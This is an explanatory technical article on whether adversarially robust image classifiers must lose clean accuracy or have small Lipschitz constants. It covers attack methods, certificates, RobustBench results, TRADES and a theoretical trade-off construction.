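# Accuracy, adversarial robustness and smoothness: is there a trade-off, and must a robust classifier have a small Lipschitz constant?

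## What do clean accuracy, robust accuracy and smoothness mean?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets their adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers have known for more than a decade that such a network can label ordinary pictures very well and still fail on a copy altered too slightly for a person to notice. The best-known remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered pictures from the start. It helps a good deal, but it usually makes the network somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures.

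Researchers have long argued about whether a classifier that resists tampering must do worse on ordinary inputs, or whether current training methods cause the drop in accuracy. A related argument is about whether a robust network needs to be smooth, as many researchers have believed. Here, a network is smooth if its output changes slowly as its input changes, whether or not the function has a derivative. Both arguments depend on exact definitions, and especially on the difference between the numbers a network computes and the label derived from them.

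### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test bed for this research, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1.

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, formally define an adversarial example as an altered input that lies within a stated distance of the original and still belongs to the same class, but that the classifier labels wrongly after labelling the original correctly. The same-class condition rules out trivial cases in which the alteration changes the true class, such as repainting a panda until the picture really shows a wombat.

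A toy calculation shows how tiny changes add up. Suppose a two-class classifier multiplies each of a picture's 3,072 numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let every weight be 0.01 or −0.01. Moving one number by 8/255, about 0.031, shifts the sum by only 0.0003. But an attacker who moves all 3,072 numbers by that amount, each up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the sum by 0.96. This can change the label of any picture whose sum was within 0.96 of zero (ignoring the limit that the numbers must stay between 0 and 1). Petersen and Zech suggest that small changes accumulating across very many input dimensions are one potential cause of adversarial examples.

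Whether a change to an input is small depends on how it is measured, and two norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest amount by which any single number changes. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, note that the choice of norm affects the kind of attack, since ℓ∞ attacks make small changes everywhere while ℓ2 attacks are more localised.

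The largest change an attacker may make is the perturbation radius, written ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual choice is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale used in image files. If every one of the image's 3,072 numbers changes by the full amount, the ℓ2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74. By comparison, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used a radius of 0.5 when they tested CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ2 attacks. But an attacker with that ℓ2 radius could change a single number by 0.5, about sixteen times as much as the ℓ∞ limit permits. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a robustness figure means very little unless the norm is given.

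### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the perturbation radius. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, whose other name for it is "astuteness", write it for a classifier g as

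$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,g(x') = y \ \text{ for all } x' \text{ with } \mathrm{dist}(x,x') \le \varepsilon\,\big].$$

"Every change" includes no change at all, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The label must also be correct, not just stable. A classifier that labels every input "cat" is perfectly stable, but if cats are one of ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy is 10%.

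Researchers can't check every possible change to a picture, so they attack the network and count the pictures it still classifies correctly. Most attacks use the loss, the number that training reduces, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker calculates how changing each of the picture's 3,072 numbers would affect the loss, then changes the picture to raise it. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step of size ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. After each one, the attacker clips any number outside the permitted radius back to its edge, then recalculates the direction.

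AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and maximise different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and the fourth is a random search that needs only the network's scores, not its gradients. A picture counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defences by this test, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reported that the leaderboard had more than 120 models.

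The share of pictures still classified correctly after these attacks is an upper estimate of robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled, because anyone can feed it the altered picture and see the wrong label, but a failed attack may have missed an altered picture that would work. A better attack can therefore only lower the estimate. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured 50.0% on their CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps and 45.8% with twenty. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a network from the same group and got 44.04%, compared with the reported 47.04%.

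Other corrections were much larger. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. Robustness figures from before about 2020 deserve some suspicion unless someone has retested the models with a stronger attack.

A certificate is a proof that no change within a given radius alters the prediction at an input. The share of test pictures that are classified correctly and have a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy. This is occasionally close to the upper bound found by attacks. In Croce and Hein's comparison, one network for handwritten digits had a verified lower bound of 93.32% and still classified 93.96% of the test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two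 figures.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation, and Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, still state the problem in the same form:

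$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{loss}(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training.

In each training step on CIFAR-10, with the settings of Mądry and colleagues, the training program draws a batch of pictures and adds random noise to each, within the radius of 8/255. Holding the weights fixed, it runs seven PGD steps of size 2/255 on every picture. It then measures the network's loss on the attacked pictures against their correct labels, works out how that loss depends on each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The update does not use the unaltered pictures directly. The program starts a new attack on the next batch, using the updated weights.

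The attacked picture depends on the weights, so it isn't obvious that the update can treat the picture as fixed while adjusting them. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, permits this if the loss is continuously differentiable and the attacker has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. They justify the update empirically, by showing that the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training.

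Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with seven steps takes eight such pairs of passes per update, where ordinary training takes one. Training against the one-step attack takes less computation, but it can cause a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. As Teymourian and colleagues describe it, accuracy against PGD collapses to nearly 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy against the one-step attack climbs and can exceed clean accuracy. The network has learned to handle the few altered pictures that the one-step attack produces and little else in the permitted region, so it would look highly robust in a test that used only the training attack.

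### Scores and decisions

A network outputs one real number per class, and a separate rule picks the class with the highest number as the label. The function that produces the numbers is the score function, and the label is the decision. With two classes, a single number f(x) is enough, and the decision is sign(f), with one class for positive scores and the other for negative ones. The proofs in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) instead use a network with one real output, and the decision is the whole-number label nearest to that output.

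Robust accuracy depends only on the labels the classifier assigns. Multiplying every score by 1,000 makes the score function 1,000 times steeper, but every picture keeps its label, so the set of adversarial examples stays the same.

The score margin is the gap between the scores of the predicted class and the runner-up, while the distance to the decision boundary is the length of the smallest input change that alters the predicted class. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 multiplies the margin by 1,000 but doesn't change the distance. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes an extreme case in which a classifier jumps from one class to the other exactly halfway between two training points of different classes. The slope at the jump is infinite, yet each point can move almost halfway to the other before its predicted class changes.

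The scale of a network's scores can also make an attack fail. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its robust accuracy against their version of PGD with the standard loss was 79.67%, which would have made it by far the most robust network of its kind. But its scores were so large that the probability of the predicted class rounded to 1 and the gradient rounded to zero, so PGD could not tell how to change the picture. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted label, made PGD's estimate much more accurate. Under the full AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 40.22%.

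### Lipschitz constants and the basic certificate

The steepness of a score function has a standard measure. The global Lipschitz constant of f is the greatest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

$$L = \sup_{x_1 \ne x_2} \frac{\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|}{\|x_1-x_2\|}.$$

A local Lipschitz constant is the same ratio taken only over a stated neighbourhood, such as all inputs within distance R of a given picture. It is never larger than the global constant and can be far smaller.

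Both depend on the norm. The toy classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 has a global constant of 30.7 in ℓ∞, because changing every input number by ε can shift the sum by 30.7ε. In ℓ2 the same function has a constant of 0.55.

Lipschitz constants matter for robustness because they yield a very simple certificate. Take the two-class rule sign(f), and suppose f has Lipschitz constant L and gives a picture x a positive score. To flip the decision, an attacker needs an altered picture x′ whose score is zero or less, so the score must fall by at least f(x). But by the definition of L, the score cannot change by more than L times the length of the alteration:

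$$|f(x)| \;\le\; |f(x)-f(x')| \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|x-x'\| \ge \frac{|f(x)|}{L}.$$

The same argument works for negative scores with the signs reversed. No change shorter than |f(x)|/L can flip the decision, whatever method the attacker uses.

With a score of 1 and L = 10, the certified distance is 0.1. If L refers to the ℓ∞ norm, that is more than three times the usual radius of 8/255, so the picture is safe from attacks within that radius. If L refers to the ℓ2 norm, 0.1 is well short of the radius of 0.5 at which Croce and Hein tested. It also doesn't guarantee safety against the ℓ∞ attacker, whose change can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, for which the bound allows the score to change by as much as 17.4.

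The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the score to the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying f by ten turns a score of 1 with L = 10 into a score of 10 with L = 100, and the certified radius is still 0.1. We therefore can't judge robustness from a Lipschitz constant without knowing the typical size of the scores.

With more than two classes, the score margin replaces |f(x)|. One class's score can fall while a rival's rises, each by up to L times the length of the input change, so the certified distance in the ℓ∞ norm is the margin divided by 2L (Abuduweili and Liu, 2024, *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*). *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used the relation between margins and Lipschitz constants to certify large networks with little computation and to train networks with larger certified regions.

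A large ratio of score to Lipschitz constant proves that a classifier is robust at a point, but a small ratio does not prove that it is fragile there. For a linear score like the toy classifier's, the certified distance is exactly the distance to the boundary. For other functions it can be much smaller. Consider a classifier of a single number x whose score is −1 up to x = 0.49, rises in a straight line to +1 at x = 0.51, and stays there. The score rises by 2 over a width of 0.02, so the global Lipschitz constant is 100 and the certified distance at x = 0 is 1/100. The actual boundary is at x = 0.5, which is 50 times the certified distance.

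Local constants recover most of that loss. Hein and Andriushchenko proved a version that uses only the steepness inside a ball of radius R around the input. The certified distance is then the smaller of R and |f(x)| divided by the local constant, and one can choose R to maximize it. In the one-number example, the score is flat within 0.49 of x = 0, so the local certificate covers 0.49 of the true 0.5. The gain was smaller in their experiments on real classifiers, where local bounds on the steepness were up to eight times lower than the global ones. They expected global bounds to do badly because an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between the classes, and the global constant would depend only on the transitions.

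## How much clean accuracy does adversarial training cost in practice?

As of April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered test images, and 73.71% under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The leaderboard's ordinarily trained network scored 94.78% and 0%. Going by these figures, robustness lowers clean accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

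That comparison understates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the robust network is much larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With the same network and training images, adversarial training at this radius usually lowers clean accuracy by 9 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, and can lower it by more than 20 points on harder datasets.

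### Data, size and the leaderboard

The table lists some of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries, all for ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. In a name like WideResNet-28-10, 28 is the number of layers and 10 is a multiplier for their width.

| Training and year | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
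| Adversarial, 2024 | WideResNet-34-20 | none | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| Adversarial, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Adversarial, 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 10 million synthetic | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| Adversarial, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2018 entry is the network of Mądry and colleagues. The current leader has 6.5 points more clean accuracy and nearly 30 points more robust accuracy. Both could rise even if there is a trade-off, because more data and larger networks moved the whole frontier, meaning the best clean accuracy available at each level of robustness. These gains therefore don't measure how much clean accuracy a researcher gives up by choosing adversarial training over ordinary training with a fixed network and dataset.

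Some papers have several entries on the leaderboard, which helps to separate the effect of data from that of network size. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) has two entries for WideResNet-70-16, which scored 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy without added images, and 91.10% and 65.87% with them. Size made almost no difference without added images, since the smaller WideResNet-34-20 from the same paper scored 85.64% and 56.82%. With added images, going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 raised clean accuracy from 89.48% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 62.76% to 65.87%.

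Synthetic images have a similar effect. They come from a generative model, which learns to produce new pictures resembling its training set. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million of them. A small network, PreActResNet-18, reached 87.35% clean accuracy and 58.50% robust accuracy, while the larger WideResNet-70-16 reached 88.74% and 66.10% with the same number of images. The larger network's advantage was 7.60 points in robust accuracy and 1.39 points in clean accuracy.

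The 2023 entry in the table uses the same architecture as the ordinary network, and its clean accuracy is only 1.1 points lower. The current leader has practically the same clean accuracy as the 2023 entry and nearly ten points more robust accuracy. The training methods also differ, so we can't attribute the whole difference to scale. Still, 10 million synthetic images seem to be enough to recover most of the lost clean accuracy, and much larger runs appear to improve mainly robust accuracy.

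Among entries trained without added images of any kind, the most robust has 8.7 points less clean accuracy than the ordinary network. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) has an entry with a better trade-off. Its clean accuracy is 88.71%, 2.6 points higher than the most robust entry's, and its robust accuracy is 57.81%, only about a quarter of a point lower.

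A few entries beat the ordinary network's clean accuracy of 94.78%. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2024) uses a third network to mix the outputs of a ResNet-152 and a robust WideResNet-70-16. The combined model reaches 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. However, 94.78% is now modest for ordinary training. An ordinary vision transformer can exceed 96%, as the next comparisons show.

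The robust accuracy figures are upper estimates, even near the top of the table. The second-ranked network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers also tested it on altered images made to fool a related network.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the attack and the dataset. *RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* presents an earlier edition of the leaderboard, which covers papers up to November 2020 and includes results for ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5. The top model against those attacks, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra images, had 80.53% robust accuracy and 94.74% clean accuracy, almost the same clean accuracy as the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, the top RobustBench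 model at the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% robust accuracy. It is a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images.

### The cost for a fixed network and dataset

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) trained five WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10, differing only in the radius of the training attack, and ran AutoAttack on each at several radii.

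| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 4/255 | Robust at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 95.37% | 25.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 94.67% | 85.66% | 44.23% | 7.42% |
| 2/255 | 93.22% | 85.56% | 57.17% | 19.96% |
| 4/255 | 90.91% | 84.95% | 63.09% | 31.49% |
| 8/255 | 86.40% | 80.94% | 60.88% | 37.51% |

Adversarial training at a radius of 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points and raises robust accuracy at that radius by 60 points. Doubling the training radius from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.5 points and raises robust accuracy at 8/255 by only 6 points. It also makes the network less robust at 4/255, so a developer who expects only weak attacks would lose both clean accuracy and robustness by training against strong ones.

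Over the whole range of radii, the network lost 9.0 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 18.1 on CIFAR-100 and 10.0 on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. A smaller network, ResNet-18, lost 11.0, 19.8 and 8.9 points, respectively.

Vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate, lose at least as much clean accuracy. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and adversarially trained all their weights at 8/255. ViT-B is a larger version of ViT-S, and Swin-B is a different transformer design about the same size as ViT-B.

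| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 96.26% | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 94.49% | 83.09% | 40.53% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 87.26% | 72.00% | 35.92% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 86.10% | 64.14% | 22.58% |
| ViT-B, Tiny-ImageNet | 80.94% | 58.82% | 14.92% |

All the networks had zero robust accuracy before adversarial training. On Tiny-ImageNet, the transformer lost 22.1 points of clean accuracy, more than twice as much as Hou and Liu's WideResNet. Pretraining probably explains part of the difference. Tiny-ImageNet's images come from ImageNet, so the transformer started with unusually high clean accuracy and had more to lose.

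In these experiments, the accuracy gap between adversarially and ordinarily trained networks narrowed slightly on CIFAR-10 when the test images were corrupted, for example by blur or noise. The adversarially trained ViT-B was 11.2 points less accurate than the ordinary version on intact images and 7.4 points less accurate on heavily corrupted ones (69.58% against 77.01%).

The main proposal in *Sparse Fine-Tuning* is to update only the weights with the largest gradients under attack, about one in twenty, and leave the rest at their pretrained values. On ViT-B, this gave 82.55% clean and 41.61% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with full adversarial training, at about the same robustness. The method saves memory, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't eliminate the trade-off.

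### TRADES: putting a price on robustness

Several of these comparisons include TRADES, a training method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019). It has a parameter that developers set according to how much clean accuracy they are willing to give up for robustness.

The method starts from a way of counting mistakes. A classifier fails the robust test on a picture for one of two reasons. Either it mislabels the unaltered picture, or it labels the unaltered picture correctly but some change within the radius alters the label. The share of pictures in the first group is the natural error, and the share in the second is the boundary error, since those pictures lie within ε of the decision boundary. No picture can be in both groups, so

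$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. We can therefore calculate both errors for any model on the leaderboard from its clean and robust accuracy. The resulting boundary error is a lower bound, because the leaderboard measures robust accuracy using attacks, which may miss the worst-case perturbation.

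| Network | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.9% | 43.1% | 56.0% |
| TRADES | 15.1% | 31.8% | 46.9% |
| Leader, April 2026 | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% |

The second and third networks have the same architecture and were trained without extra images, although the TRADES network used a radius of 0.031, slightly less than 8/255. Its natural error was 2.2 points higher than the other network's, and its boundary error was 11.3 points lower. Even for the current leader, three quarters of the robust error comes from images that the network classifies correctly before they are perturbed.

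Training can't minimise these counts directly, because a small adjustment to the weights usually changes no labels and so gives no indication of which way to go. Zhang and colleagues replaced each count with a quantity that varies gradually:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

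Here p_θ(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. The weight β sets the price of the second term relative to the first. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ.)

In each training step, the program searches for the altered picture x′ on which the network's probabilities differ most from those on the original. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the two terms. Only the first term uses the correct label. The second compares the network's output on the altered picture with its output on the original, whereas ordinary adversarial training compares the output on the altered picture with the correct label.

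To see the effect of β, suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a cat and 0.4 on the worst altered copy. The first term is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, and the second is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ 0.55. A useless network that answers 50–50 for every picture has a first term of 0.69 and a second term of zero. With β = 1, the first network has the lower total, 0.66 against 0.69. With β = 6, its total rises to 3.41, while the useless network's stays at 0.69. Real training has better options than answering 50–50, but a high β still favors less confident predictions on pictures where an alteration can change the network's answer.

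Hou and Liu tried two weights on a ResNet-18. At a weight of 0.2, clean accuracy was 91.49%, but accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 was only 3.31%. At 2.0, the figures were 81.92% and 41.50%. Plain adversarial training did better than the higher weight on both measures, with 84.07% clean accuracy and 43.10% under attack.

Other comparisons are more favourable to TRADES. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, measured 79.67% clean accuracy and 47.62% under AutoAttack for TRADES on a ResNet-18, against 82.92% and 46.74% for plain adversarial training. TRADES thus lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.9 of robustness. On the ViT-B in the *Sparse Fine-Tuning* experiments, it was ahead by 1.2 points on clean accuracy and 0.2 on robust accuracy. Hou and Liu also cite an earlier finding that plain adversarial training can reach comparable trade-offs if the training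 radius is adjusted. TRADES seems to be useful mainly as a convenient way to adjust the balance between clean accuracy and robustness, and less as a way to gain robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

### A network that takes the radius as an input

The most striking figures from a controlled experiment come from Hou and Liu's method, which replaces a set of networks for different radii with a single network. This network takes the radius as a second input, which a small additional network converts into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's internal features. During training, the program draws a radius at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, attacks the picture at that radius, and feeds the same radius to the network.

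They varied how often the program draws zero, which means training on an unaltered picture. With zero drawn 20% of the time, a WideResNet-28-10 scored 94.19% on unaltered pictures and 48.27% under attack at 8/255. The scores were 94.56% and 46.63% with zero drawn a third of the time, and 94.91% and 43.71% with zero drawn half the time. Going from 20% to half therefore raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.6 points. The pattern is less regular on a ResNet-18, where going from 20% to 43% raised clean accuracy from 92.08% to 93.85% and robust accuracy from 43.45% to 45.16%.

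The clean accuracy above 94% and the robust accuracy near 48% come from different settings of the same network. Together they would mean almost no loss of clean accuracy for a network of this size trained without added images. But Hou and Liu set the network's radius input to zero when they test unaltered images and to 8/255 when they test attacked ones. In real use, nobody knows which images an attacker has altered, so the input can't be matched to the image this way. With the input fixed at 8/255, the ResNet-18 version scored 87.44% clean and 45.16% robust. With the input fixed at zero, it scored 93.85% and 11.68%. The results at 8/255 are still better than plain adversarial training's 84.07% and 43.10%, but by much less than the 94% and 48% figures suggest.

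These figures also come from PGD with twenty steps. At 8/255, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the robust accuracy of the WideResNet version with 94.56% clean accuracy from 46.63% to 24.47%, and that of the plainly trained network from 45.09% to 37.51%. Hou and Liu write that their method matches or surpasses the best plain network under all three attacks they tried, but their AutoAttack results at the larger radii contradict this. Their experiment is better evidence about how clean examples affect training than about how little clean accuracy a network can lose in becoming robust.

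### Methods that claim to raise both figures

Two recent papers report higher clean and robust accuracy than plain adversarial training achieves, and both attribute the trade-off to how training treats images near the decision boundary.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared the scores of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 before and after an attack. The scores changed less on the pictures where the attack succeeded than on those where it failed, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Wang and Liu infer that the network has already suppressed the attack's effect on the successfully attacked pictures, perhaps too much, and that the trouble is a decision boundary that runs too close to them. A simpler reading of part of this result is that pictures with a small score margin need only a small change in the scores to flip.

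The proposed remedy, RPAT, adds a term to the training loss. This term penalises the network when its scores at the midpoint between an image and its attacked copy differ from the average of its scores for the two. This trains the network to change its scores evenly between the two images rather than keep them constant.

Wang, Ye and colleagues studied training pictures near the decision boundary, whose classification an attack of only 0.8/255 could change. Varying the training attack on these pictures between zero and 0.8/255 affected clean accuracy but hardly changed the final robustness. Weakening the attack on all the other pictures greatly reduced robustness. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a weaker attack only on the pictures near the boundary. It also makes two varied copies of each picture, attacks both, blends the results, and trains the network to give the blend a prediction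 midway between its predictions for the two unattacked copies.

The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under AutoAttack. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified pictures differently from correctly classified ones. Consistency training trains the model to make similar predictions on attacked versions of two augmented copies of the same picture.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
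|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| Plain, with RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| TRADES, with RPAT | 80.02% | 47.47% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% |
| MART, with RPAT | 75.44% | 47.03% |
| Consistency training | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| Consistency training, with RPAT | 84.12% | 48.98% |

Both methods improve on plain adversarial training, raising clean accuracy by less than a point and robustness by a little over a point. But adding RPAT to TRADES or MART raises one and lowers the other. With a WideResNet-28-10, RAAT raised robustness by 0.8 points and clean accuracy by only 0.05 points, which is well within the variation between runs.

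These gains are also small compared with the differences between laboratories' results. For plain adversarial training of a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, *Robust Alignment* gives a robust accuracy of 50.96%, while Hou and Liu measured 37.51% with the same attack. One known difference is that Wang, Ye and colleagues kept the version of the network that did best against PGD during training. Routine training choices can apparently change the result by thirteen points, so a one-point improvement is weak evidence that a method is better.

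The two papers also don't compare their networks with ordinarily trained ones. In Hou and Liu's experiments, a ResNet-18 with ordinary training reached 95.09%, about 11 points above the best clean accuracy in the table. RPAT and RAAT improve adversarial training slightly but leave nearly all of this gap.

### A measurement on text

Clean accuracy fell much less in the one experiment that Hou and Liu ran on language. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to sort news articles by topic, and attacked it with TextFooler, a program that swaps words for similar ones. Instead of a radius, the attack has a threshold on how different the replacement words may be. The ordinary classifier scored 94.2% on unaltered articles and 7.9% under attack at the loosest threshold, 0.9. Adversarial training at that threshold lowered clean accuracy by only 1.1 points, to 93.1%, and raised accuracy under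 attack to 23.3%, so the classifier still got most articles wrong when attacked.

### Earlier evidence

The belief that robustness and accuracy conflict comes in large part from two 2018 studies. One of them, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* by Su, Zhang and colleagues, compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller image changes were generally enough to fool the more accurate ones. None of the 18 had been adversarially trained, and all were fairly easy to fool, so the study doesn't measure how much accuracy a given network loses when someone trains it to resist attacks.

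In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on training sets of different sizes. With very few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. As the number of examples grew, ordinary training came to give higher clean accuracy. A plausible explanation is that attacked copies act as extra training examples, which help when real ones are scarce.

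This is compatible with the leaderboard, where additional images bring robust networks closer to the ordinary one, because only the robust networks there receive the additional images. Tsipras and colleagues gave both kinds of network the same number of examples at each step. They thought the loss of accuracy might not be just a defect of training, and supported this with a theorem about an artificial data distribution in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

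## When is a loss of accuracy mathematically unavoidable?

That theorem covers every possible classifier, however much data and computing power are used to train it. No experiment on photographs could prove such a general claim, because someone might later find a better classifier. A proof needs an exact description of how the data are distributed. Nobody has one for photographs, so researchers invent distributions simple enough to analyse. Their results are certain for the invented data, but apply to photographs only if photographs meet the same assumptions.

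There is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness only if the most robust classifier has to be less accurate on clean, unaltered inputs than some other classifier. A limit on robustness does not by itself imply a trade-off. On some data no classifier can be very robust, yet the classifier with the highest clean accuracy may still be the most robust one.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

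Tsipras and colleagues built a two-class problem in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₁, which equals the label with probability p. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is a small number η times the label:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}\;\;\,y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

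Take p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only about 51% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only the average therefore has higher clean accuracy than one that uses only the strong feature.

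An ℓ∞ attacker with radius ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This moves their means from 0.03y to −0.03y, their means for the other class. Their average then gives the right label only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't alter its sign.

To extend this to every classifier, let A be a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and B its error rate on those whose strong feature disagrees. Its clean error is pA + (1−p)B. Consider an input with label +1 whose strong feature is also +1. After the attack, its weak features follow the distribution for class −1, so the classifier can't tell it from an unaltered input of class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. An answer of +1 would be a mistake on the unaltered input, but it is correct on the attacked one. Averaged over both labels,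 the classifier is therefore right with probability B on attacked inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label. By the same reasoning, it is right with probability A on the others. Other attacks may do even more damage, so for p ≥ ½

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\; pB+(1-p)A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big[pA+(1-p)B\big]=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{clean error}.$$
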